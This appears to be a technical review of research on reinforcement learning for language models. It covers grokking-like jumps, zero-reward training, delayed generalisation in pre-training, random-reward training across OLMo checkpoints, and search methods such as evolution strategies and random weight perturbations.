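Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, investigated whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it cannot do at all. They needed problems that were absent from any model's training data, so they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles. In the HAS puzzles, the program has to accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

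Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts at each. It failed all 12,800 attempts on the 100 test problems, so its true success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. No program did, so every advantage was zero.

The team then trained the model in two stages. In the first, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed, so the model could learn from small improvements. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with well under 1 per cent of programs passing every test. In the second stage, the team returned to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent, and the trained model could solve all the test problems.

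The jump that Sun and colleagues call grokking followed 450 steps in which the training reward was flat. The model was failing its training problems during those steps, whereas a network that groks has already solved them. The curves for the team's other examples also plot success on training problems. The results include no period in which the model solved its training problems but failed on new ones, so "late learning" describes the jump better than "late generalisation".

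A flat curve followed by a jump needs no special explanation in reinforcement learning. Take Rad and colleagues' equation for a choice between a right and a wrong answer. With a perfect checker, and with s for the model's success rate, it becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\eta\,\big[s(1-s)\big]^{3/2}$$

Successes are rare at first, so the model has little to learn from, and each improvement makes further successes more common. According to this equation, the climb from 0.1 to 1 per cent takes about four times as long as the climb from 10 to 90 per cent. The equation assumes large groups of rollouts. With the 16 rollouts per question that Sun's team used, the early climb would take even longer, because most groups would contain no success. The model may also have made hidden progress during the flat stretch, as Nanda's networks did, but the shape of the curve isn't evidence of that.

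Whatever it is called, the result is evidence against some researchers' view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. Pass@128 rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The partial reward made this possible by supplying information that the all-or-nothing reward could not.

The team saw similar jumps with Nemotron-14B, which is from a different model family, on the HAS problems, and with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a second set of Manufactoria problems. The success rate of Qwen3-4B-Instruct collapsed when training continued. The published settings list a single seed, so the timing of a jump might differ considerably in a repeat run.

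A long flat stretch uses a lot of compute, since 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs. The team tried to shorten the stretch by adding the model's earlier successful answers to new groups. The jump came sooner, but the climb after it was slower. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also brought the jump forward, but it made training less stable.

### Which skills transfer after the jump

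To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used another set of problems, in which the model writes a program to simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 basic problems from six families, such as rotating containers and gravity. The model could already solve a few of them, so the team used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70 per cent around step 200. The table gives the results on new problems after 300 steps.

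| Test problems | Solved after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as the training problems | 70–85 |
| One level harder | 50–75 |
| Two levels harder | 15–50 |
| Three levels harder | Below 10 |
| Two trained skills combined, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70 |
| A new kind of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path | Near 0 |

Before training, the model had solved almost none of the harder or combined problems. Sun and colleagues think skills combined well because a program can include the code for both skills. A repeating path requires the model to identify a special property of the starting conditions, and none of the training problems had taught it to look for one.

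### When no answer earns a reward

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied the problem that Sun's first stage was meant to solve. In their task, ten paths of length ten lead out from the centre of a network, and the model has to list the nodes from the centre to a given end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found a correct path. Prakash and Buvanesh tried a GRPO variant and three methods designed for scarce rewards, but the success rate stayed at zero with all four.

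Two of the three methods give credit for individual steps of an answer. VinePPO restarts the model before and after a step and compares how often it succeeds from each point. If the model never succeeds, the difference is always zero. The second method has another model, called a prover, finish the answers instead. Prakash and Buvanesh trained two provers, one that could solve about 65 per cent of the problems and one that could solve about 85 per cent. These gave non-zero credit for roughly half of the steps, but the model being trained still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating the same characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers worked too differently from that model. The third method, which aims for at least one success in several attempts, produced very large negative updates, which also led to repetitive text.

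All four methods worked on a smaller version of the task with three paths of length three. The model could already solve about 20 per cent of those problems, so it had some successes to learn from.

Changing the training data worked on the hard task. When Prakash and Buvanesh made half the training problems easier, with five paths of length five, the model learned to solve the hard ones too, using the GRPO variant and the usual all-or-nothing reward. One of their provers, trained only on the easier problems, solved about 65 per cent of the hard ones. Ordinary transfer can therefore produce the first correct solutions to the hard problems, which further training can build on.

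Some easy problems did not help. When the easy problems had only two paths, the model learned to check two paths and then give up. When the paths had length two, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases the average reward stalled near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the data.

Sun and colleagues found the same with Manufactoria. They first trained the model on one of two other problem families of similar difficulty, then on HAS. The model achieved near-complete success on HAS after training on matching colour patterns, but not after training on reading the colours as binary numbers. The easier problems evidently have to require a similar method, not just be suitably difficult.

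These results also suggest why partial rewards worked for Sun's team while the two step-by-step methods failed. The model can earn a partial reward for a program that passes only some of its tests, before it has written one that passes them all. VinePPO gives no credit until some attempt reaches the right answer. But on a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND, the partial reward rose a little and then stalled, and no program ever passed every test.

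*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, when a model trains on a mixture of short and much longer tasks, the reward on each longer task stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Before the rise, training on the shorter tasks continues to improve features that the longer ones need, even after the model has mastered the shorter ones. Small networks that grok show a similar continued improvement. The paper also calls the jump in reward grokking, although the longer tasks are in the training data, so the model has not fitted all its examples before the jump.

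### What counts as learned in pre-training

Delayed generalisation is harder to identify in pre-training, because a model sees most of the text only once and there is no matching set of held-out examples. Some researchers use the word grokking without requiring that the model has first fitted its training data. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that learn facts from biographies. Their accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. During the plateau, the models relied on the wording of the sentence and had barely begun to learn about the person named in it. The loss was also flat during this period, so the models had not yet learned the facts they were training on.

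Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, do set a condition for having fitted a passage. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Li and colleagues count a passage as memorised from a given checkpoint if, at that checkpoint t and every later one,

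$$\ell(t)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad|\ell(t)-\ell(T)|\le\delta$$

Here ℓ is the average loss per token on the passage, T is the final checkpoint and δ is 0.05. They chose ε separately for each subject, so that 20 to 25 per cent of the passages qualified before the final checkpoint.

The loss threshold ε is very lenient. In a check on chemistry text, Li and colleagues tried values from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 for the correct next token, whereas a model that had memorised a passage would give most of its tokens a probability close to 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a passage can also pass the test before the model has trained on it. In that case, the low loss is a sign of generalisation.

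To measure generalisation, the team briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and then gave it benchmark questions. They counted a question as learned from the checkpoint after which the model almost always answered it correctly. They grouped the passages by when the model had memorised them and the questions by when it had learned them, then paired groups with similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they plot, test accuracy jumps after the training loss has levelled off, and the delay is longer for passages memorised later.

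The method could produce much of this pattern by itself. If a group contains only questions that the model began to answer reliably at a certain checkpoint, the group's accuracy has to jump there. The length of the delay also depends on the threshold ε, because a higher value makes passages count as memorised earlier. Li and colleagues varied the threshold to check its effect on the model's internal routing, not on the delay. A comparison with randomly paired groups would also help. Each group of passages is paired with one group of questions, so if both sets covered the same checkpoints, the average delay over all pairs would be zero.

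After the loss on a group of passages had levelled off, the model began to route passages on the same subject through more similar sequences of experts. Pairs of one mathematics passage and one code passage showed no such trend. Routing similarity also had an absolute correlation of at least 0.92 with test accuracy in all four subjects. However, this covers at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate. The routing results suggest that the model continues to reorganise itself after its loss on a passage has settled, but they do not establish that generalisation was delayed.

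### Phrases that a model has and has not seen

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that Li's team had no held-out set and that the instruction training may have affected the results. Their design avoids both problems. They trained small models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

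For each pair, the team identified the phrase containing the grammatical contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They classed the pair as exposed if either version appeared word for word in the training text, and used the unexposed pairs as the held-out set. The lag is the number of steps between the two groups reaching 80 per cent accuracy. The table gives the range of lags over three runs of the 60-million-parameter model, and how many of those runs had a lag longer than random splits of the same size would explain.

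| Grammatical contrast | Lag (steps) | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| Sentences beginning with "there" | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

(In one run, the unexposed pairs in the second subject–verb set never reached 80 per cent.) The other two model sizes also generally showed a lag.

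This is better evidence of a delay than Li's, because the team compares like with like and tests whether the lag could be due to chance. But exposure may not cause the lag. Phrases that appear in the training text tend to contain common words, and a model learns common words first, so it might do better on the exposed pairs even if it had never seen those exact phrases. The random splits do not rule this out, because they match the size of the groups but not how common their words are. Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases with equally common words would be more convincing.

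The choice of contrasts also matters. The team started with BLiMP's 67 and removed those that the models learned very early or never learned well, and those that did not suit the method. This left the six in the table, and the team then dropped the one without a lag from its main analysis.

Even if the lag is real, it is a mild form of grokking. An accuracy of 80 per cent is well short of a complete fit, and accuracy on the unexposed pairs caught up within a few hundred steps, whereas Power's network needed close to a million. The unexposed pairs are also not entirely new to the model, which has seen the same grammatical rules in other sentences. Muckatira and colleagues recognise these differences and call their result an analogue of grokking. Their largest model is also tiny by current standards, so the result provides little evidence about when a large model acquires a skill.

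### Are late gains from random rewards grokking?

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards took longer to raise scores than most other rewards did. This late rise differs from grokking, though it looks a little like it. Grokking begins once a network has fitted its training examples, and a model cannot fit rewards that the trainer draws at random for every rollout.

A trainer could give the model something to fit by assigning each question a fixed random answer and rewarding only that answer. The model might then memorise the answers, but there would be no rule behind them to discover. Zhu and Kang tried this with random whole numbers, and their model performed worse after training than before.

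The timing doesn't match either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had made almost three-quarters of its 300-step gain by step 150, and its use of code increased gradually. Neither change followed a long plateau like the one in Power's network.

Slow drift describes the effect of random rewards better than delayed generalisation does. Random updates move the model a little at a time, clipping may push it steadily in one direction, and its score changes once it has moved far enough to answer differently. Drift also explains why Oertell's and Chen's runs with random rewards gave such different results. Improvement comes sooner when training pushes the model more directly. The entropy bonus, for example, needed only about 20 steps.

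Sun's team uses the term "grokking" for training with correct rewards, and the one-example team contrasts grokking with its own results. Neither team applies the term to random rewards.

In both random-reward training and grokking, something keeps changing the network when it has little or nothing left to learn from the training signal. In small networks this can be weight decay, and in one-example training it is mainly the entropy bonus. In those two cases, the training examples still limit how the network can change, because it is penalised whenever it starts getting them wrong. Random rewards set no such limit, so the same process can improve one run and damage another.

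## Autumn 2026: random rewards across a model's training history, and whether they amount to search

Random rewards can improve or damage a model, depending partly on how much training it has already had. In September 2026, Mao and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning from 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, 25 from pre-training and 12 from mid-training. Shao's team had seen no real improvement from random rewards in the finished model.

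### Thirty-seven checkpoints of one model

The team generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. In one, Victor buys three pages at $8 each with $84, and the model must work out his change. Because the problems were new, the model could not rely on memorised answers to old benchmarks. In each of 500 steps, the model wrote four rollouts for one question. Depending on the run, the trainer either rewarded the correct rollouts or gave each rollout a 50% chance of reward. The team trained a small set of added parameters and left the original weights fixed. For every checkpoint, they ran the training with four random seeds for correct rewards and eight for random rewards.

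The table shows three of the checkpoints, with gains in percentage points.

| Training so far | Score before (%) | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best random-reward run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3,896 billion tokens (end of pre-training) | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 | 13.0 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5 | +85.9 | +26.8 | 77.5 |

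Mao and colleagues call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent and the other four between 2.5 and 17.5 per cent, so the mean of 26.8 does not describe a typical run.

The last stage is also unstable. Over the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The published scores of all 96 runs give an average gain of about 3.7 points, but only because a few runs improved greatly; 56 runs lost accuracy and 39 gained it. Many improvements did not last. In tests run every 100 steps, 35 runs scored at least 50 per cent at least once, but only 15 did so at the end. With correct rewards, every run ended above 95 per cent at eleven of the twelve checkpoints.

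Part of the difference between stages comes from scoring. Some untrained checkpoints answered the question and then wrote another one, so the scoring program could take the number from the wrong place. When the team ignored everything from the extra question onward, the checkpoint from the end of pre-training scored 41.5 per cent instead of 2.5. About half of its 79.5-point gain may therefore have come from learning when to stop. The early mid-training checkpoint scored 14.5 per cent instead of 13.5, so stopping sooner does not explain its gains, but the format of its answers did change. The prompt asked for the final answer on a separate marked line, and in 11 of the 15 random-reward runs that ended above 50 per cent, the model never gave a correct answer in that form.

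The developers had also put school word problems into the mid-training data, including the training questions from the well-known GSM8K collection. The later checkpoints had therefore been trained on this kind of task, and the study cannot separate the effect of that training from a more general change in the model.

A model's score before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to how much it will improve. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5 per cent. With correct rewards, the first gained 1.8 points on average and the second gained 27.6. The later checkpoint gained more with all four seeds, but four pairs are too few for a firm statistical conclusion.

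The team found a similar order when it trained on worked solutions instead of rewards. Full solutions began to help at earlier checkpoints than solutions with the numbers hidden. This suggests that the pattern is not specific to GRPO, but the comparison relies on values recovered from an old chart, without results for individual seeds.

### The same rollouts with different learners

Chen and colleagues had attributed the advantage of stronger models to their rollouts, since a model that is usually right writes fewer wrong answers that a coin toss could reward. To remove that advantage, Mao and colleagues had the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint each write a set of rollouts, then trained both checkpoints on both sets with the same coin-toss rewards. They repeated this 16 times, without clipping.

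| Rollouts from | Checkpoint trained | Score before (%) | Mean gain | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

When two checkpoints train on the same rollouts, the same wrong answers are rewarded by chance in both runs, so rollout quality cannot explain why one checkpoint gains more. Rollout quality may still affect the gains, because the mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from its own rollouts than from the other set.

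The evidence is stronger for how much the checkpoints change than for whether they improve. One of the six comparisons the team planned in advance remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. With the pre-training rollouts, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed by an average of 13.6 points, up or down, and the pre-training checkpoint's score changed by an average of 1.8.

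Under the other scoring method, the pre-training checkpoint fell from 41.5 per cent to 28.8 with one set of rollouts and 21.2 with the other, while the mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5 to 38.4 and 39.3. The two checkpoints clearly respond differently to the same training, but here the one that started higher got worse. This does not refute Chen's theory, which concerns models training on their own rollouts.

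### Prompts made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues also varied the training prompts. They trained the final mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5 per cent, with random rewards on five kinds of prompt. Four of these began with an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer. The test questions were always real arithmetic problems.

| Training prompt | Runs | Mean gain | Best run (%) | Runs gaining over 10 points | Runs ending at 5% or below |
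|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and real question | 32 | −6.6 | 78.0 | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and question with its words shuffled | 16 | −4.9 | 55.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated exam question | 16 | +2.8 | 86.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | −3.0 | 68.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | −0.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

A large gain evidently did not require a real question. Only training on unrelated exam questions raised the mean score, and that was because of one run, which jumped from 18.5 to 86.5 per cent in the last 100 steps. Without that run, the mean would have been below the starting score.

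The instruction mattered more. With it, 16 of the 32 random-token runs moved up or down by more than 10 points, while none did without it. The evidence that the instruction makes improvement more likely is much weaker, since four successes with it and none without it could easily be luck. The team also excluded digits and words such as "solve" from the prompts without an instruction, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

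The added parameters grew to about the same size with and without the instruction, so the model changed in both cases. A result from the paper helps to explain why only one kind of change affected arithmetic. For a fair coin and groups of G rollouts, an idealised random-reward update ĝ averages zero and has the covariance

$$ \mathrm{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F(\theta;x)$$

F describes how widely the gradients for different answers spread, given a model θ and prompt x, so the model and prompt determine which directions the updates can take. If the prompt includes a maths instruction, the model writes something like a solution, and random updates then change how it writes solutions. The model writes other text when the prompt contains only random tokens.

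Two other base models behaved similarly, though less clearly. With the instruction and random tokens, Qwen2.5-7B ended between 0 and 91.5 per cent over eight runs, with a mean gain of 6.6 points. Without the instruction, it stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B had one run at 64.0 per cent with the instruction, but its mean fell by 8.9 points.

### Code, lookup and other models

On other tasks, the best runs and the averages lead to different conclusions. In the lookup task, the model reads facts about invented people and cities and answers questions such as where someone's teacher lives. Correct rewards raised accuracy from 3 to about 97 per cent as early as 462 billion tokens into training, when they still did little for arithmetic. With random rewards, four mid-training checkpoints that started between 46.5 and 66.0 per cent ended between 35.0 and 81.0 per cent in their best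 runs. Mao and colleagues count this as a similar pattern of development, but the published scores imply that random rewards lowered average accuracy at all four checkpoints, by 7 to 37 points.

On short Python problems, the best random-reward run reached 19.0 per cent, compared with 27.0 for correct rewards. The mean change at the four mid-training checkpoints was between −2.3 and +2.4 points.

The OLMo-3 7B results support the three stages better. Random rewards lowered the model's average arithmetic score both at the end of pre-training and early in mid-training. At the end of mid-training they raised it from 30.0 to 47.7 per cent, and the best of eight runs reached 90.0 per cent. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B became receptive only at the last checkpoint tested. Correct rewards raised its score from 3 per cent to 54 per cent in one run and 78 per cent in another, while random rewards never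 raised it above 7.5 per cent.

### What a coin toss cannot reveal

Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Let R be the reward for a rollout, C whether the rollout is correct, X the question and H the history of the run so far. If R is an independent coin toss, then

$$I(R;C\mid H,X)=0$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

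A second part of the theorem covers the whole run. If the same model is trained twice with the same random draws but different answer keys, both runs start with the same parameters, so the model writes the same rollouts. The coin tosses also match, so the updates are identical, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. Both runs therefore produce exactly the same model, even if one of the answer keys is nonsense.

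The theorem rules out only the rewards as a source of information. The prompts still describe the task, and the model still has everything it learned in pre-training. The team also chose its learning rate after 1,224 exploratory runs, which it had scored against correct answers.

Because the rewards supply no answers, the team proposes using random-reward training to measure what a model could learn to do without being told which answers are right. It defines reachability as

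$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A}\ \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

Here θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, B the training budget, J the test score and U the chance events of a run. The average is over U, and the supremum is over training methods 𝒜, limited here to those that never use correct answers. Random-reward training is one such method, so its mean gain is a lower bound on the best average improvement these methods can achieve.

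That limit can be far too low. In Shao's experiments, rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer, which also needs no answer key, produced a larger gain than random rewards did. Where the mean gain is negative, the limit is useless, because the model would do better without the training.

The definition also uses the average run, whereas most of the paper's charts show the best one. The best of eight runs does not estimate reachability as defined, because finding it requires the correct answers, which cannot be used under the definition. Mao and colleagues also say their theory implies that correct rewards must do at least as well as random ones. The experiments mostly agree, but the theory does not establish this, because its inequality compares random rewards only with other methods that use no answers.

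### Random rewards as a search

A search for a better model needs candidates, a test that separates good ones from bad ones, and a rule for keeping those that pass. Random-reward training supplies only the candidates. Each update produces a slightly different model, but the random rewards do not measure whether it is better, and the next update changes it again whether or not it had improved.

Training with random rewards has no rule for keeping improvements, so it can undo them. Mao and colleagues gave the early mid-training checkpoint correct rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. Three of five runs ended with large gains. The other two reached 78.5 and 90.5 per cent by step 100, then fell to 1.0 and 3.0 per cent as random updates destroyed what the correct rewards had found.

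Someone who trains several models with random rewards and keeps the best scorer does carry out a search, and the test score supplies the missing information. If V is the answer key, C the collection of N finished models and C_K the chosen one, then

$$I(V;C_K\mid C)\le\log_2 N$$

because the choice amounts to naming a number from 1 to N. Choosing one of eight runs can convey at most three bits about correctness. If the trainer also chooses among five checkpoints from each run, there are 40 candidates and the limit is 5.3 bits. Even a single bit can be valuable, since it is enough to choose between a model that is always right and one that is always wrong.

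The 32 runs on real questions show how much selecting among runs can matter. They lost 6.6 points on average, but the best run gained 57.5. Three of the 32 gained more than 10 points. At that rate, a batch of eight runs would contain at least one such gain about 55 per cent of the time.

Selecting the best scorer also inflates the winning score, because that model was probably lucky in the test. Suppose eight models all have a true accuracy of 20 per cent, and each takes a separate test of 200 questions. The highest score will be about 24 per cent on average. A second test on new questions removes this bias. Luck of this size could explain a gain of a few points, but not a run that scores 78 per cent.

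Picking the best run is an inefficient way to use labelled questions. Testing eight finished models on 200 questions means checking 1,600 answers, after 4,000 training steps. A single run with correct rewards checks 2,000 answers in 500 steps. At the same checkpoint, all four of the runs with correct rewards ended at 99 per cent or higher.

### Evolution strategies

Other methods use random changes and do search, because a score decides which changes survive. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one of the oldest to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round they make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise, ε_n, to all the parameters of each copy. Every copy answers the training questions and receives an average reward. The team converts these rewards into standardised scores Z_n, by the same formula that GRPO uses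 for advantages, and updates the model:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

where N is the number of copies and α sets the step size. The model moves towards the noise that raised the reward and away from the noise that lowered it. Information about correctness enters through Z_n in every round. If coin tosses replaced the rewards, Z_n would be unrelated to ε_n and the average update would be zero, as in unclipped GRPO.

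The team tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the better of two GRPO set-ups reached 32.5. Over seven models, the average gain was 36.4 points, against 21.4 for GRPO with the same number of training evaluations. These accuracy results come from one task, so they do not show that the method is better in general.

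Qiu and colleagues suggest that noise in the parameters makes learning steadier than noise in the tokens does. GRPO samples a new token at every position, so it is hard to tell which of those choices led to the reward. In evolution strategies, each copy of the model always chooses its most probable token, so a single draw of parameter noise determines the whole answer.

### Choosing among random weight changes

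Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, reduced the search to one round. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, tests each on a small set of labelled examples, and keeps the best 50. These 50 copies vote on the answer to each new question. Information about correctness enters only when the trainer picks the 50, and by the same counting argument as for runs, that choice can convey at most about 400 bits.

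Random guessing of this kind would be hopeless if improvements were rare. Gan and Isola therefore measured the share of random changes that raise a model's score by at least a margin m:

$$\delta(m)=P\big[s(\theta+\varepsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big]$$

where s is the score and ε the random change. The share rose steadily with model size in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For some tasks, most random changes helped.

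They suggest this may partly explain the gains from random rewards. If most small changes improve a model's score, a random walk will improve it without any search. This could apply to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score many different prompts could also improve. This explanation does not fit OLMo-2's arithmetic results, where more mid-training runs lost accuracy than gained it.

Gan and Isola split RandOpt's gain on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into 19.0 points from format and 12.3 from questions the model had previously got wrong. This breakdown implies a starting score of about 56 per cent, but elsewhere in the paper they report 79.8 per cent for the same model and benchmark. The size of the gain therefore seems to depend on how strictly the scorer treats format.

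In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that changing the weights was unnecessary. They instead added a random number to the logit of each vocabulary token. Each candidate had its own set of numbers, which stayed the same for every question. With selection and voting as before, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for random weight changes with the same number of candidates.

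Dufour and colleagues also separated the effect of selection from that of voting. The unaltered model scored 77.7 per cent when it answered each question 50 times and the most common answer was taken as final. Voting uses no correct answers, so most of the gain in a strong model required no search. Selection helped more when the model was weak. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored at most 34.3 per cent with voting alone and 37.4 with selected weight changes. They tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, so larger ones might benefit from weight changes in ways that this method cannot reproduce.

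Selected candidates often lose their advantage on new questions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 300 random weight changes and kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions. On average, only a fifth of those 20 still improved the model on a separate set of GSM8K questions, and in 6 of the 18 models none did.

### Random bonuses for exploration

Older reinforcement learning also uses randomness to find new behaviour. Chen and colleagues note that it usually does so through random choices of action or through bonuses for actions that the system has rarely tried. Random network distillation, which OpenAI researchers introduced for video games in 2018, is a bonus of this kind. It uses a network f with fixed random parameters and trains a second network, f̂, to predict the first one's output on each game state s that the player visits. The bonus is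 the prediction error:

$$b(s)=\lVert\hat f(s)-f(s)\rVert^2$$

The error is small for familiar states, because the second network has trained on them, and large for unfamiliar ones. The random network contains no knowledge of the game, but the bonus depends on where the player has been, so it carries information about novelty. The game's score separately provides information about success and reinforces useful discoveries.

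A reward decided by a coin toss provides neither kind of information. A new way of solving a problem is as likely to earn a reward as one the model has already used a thousand times, so random rewards do not direct the model towards anything it has not tried.
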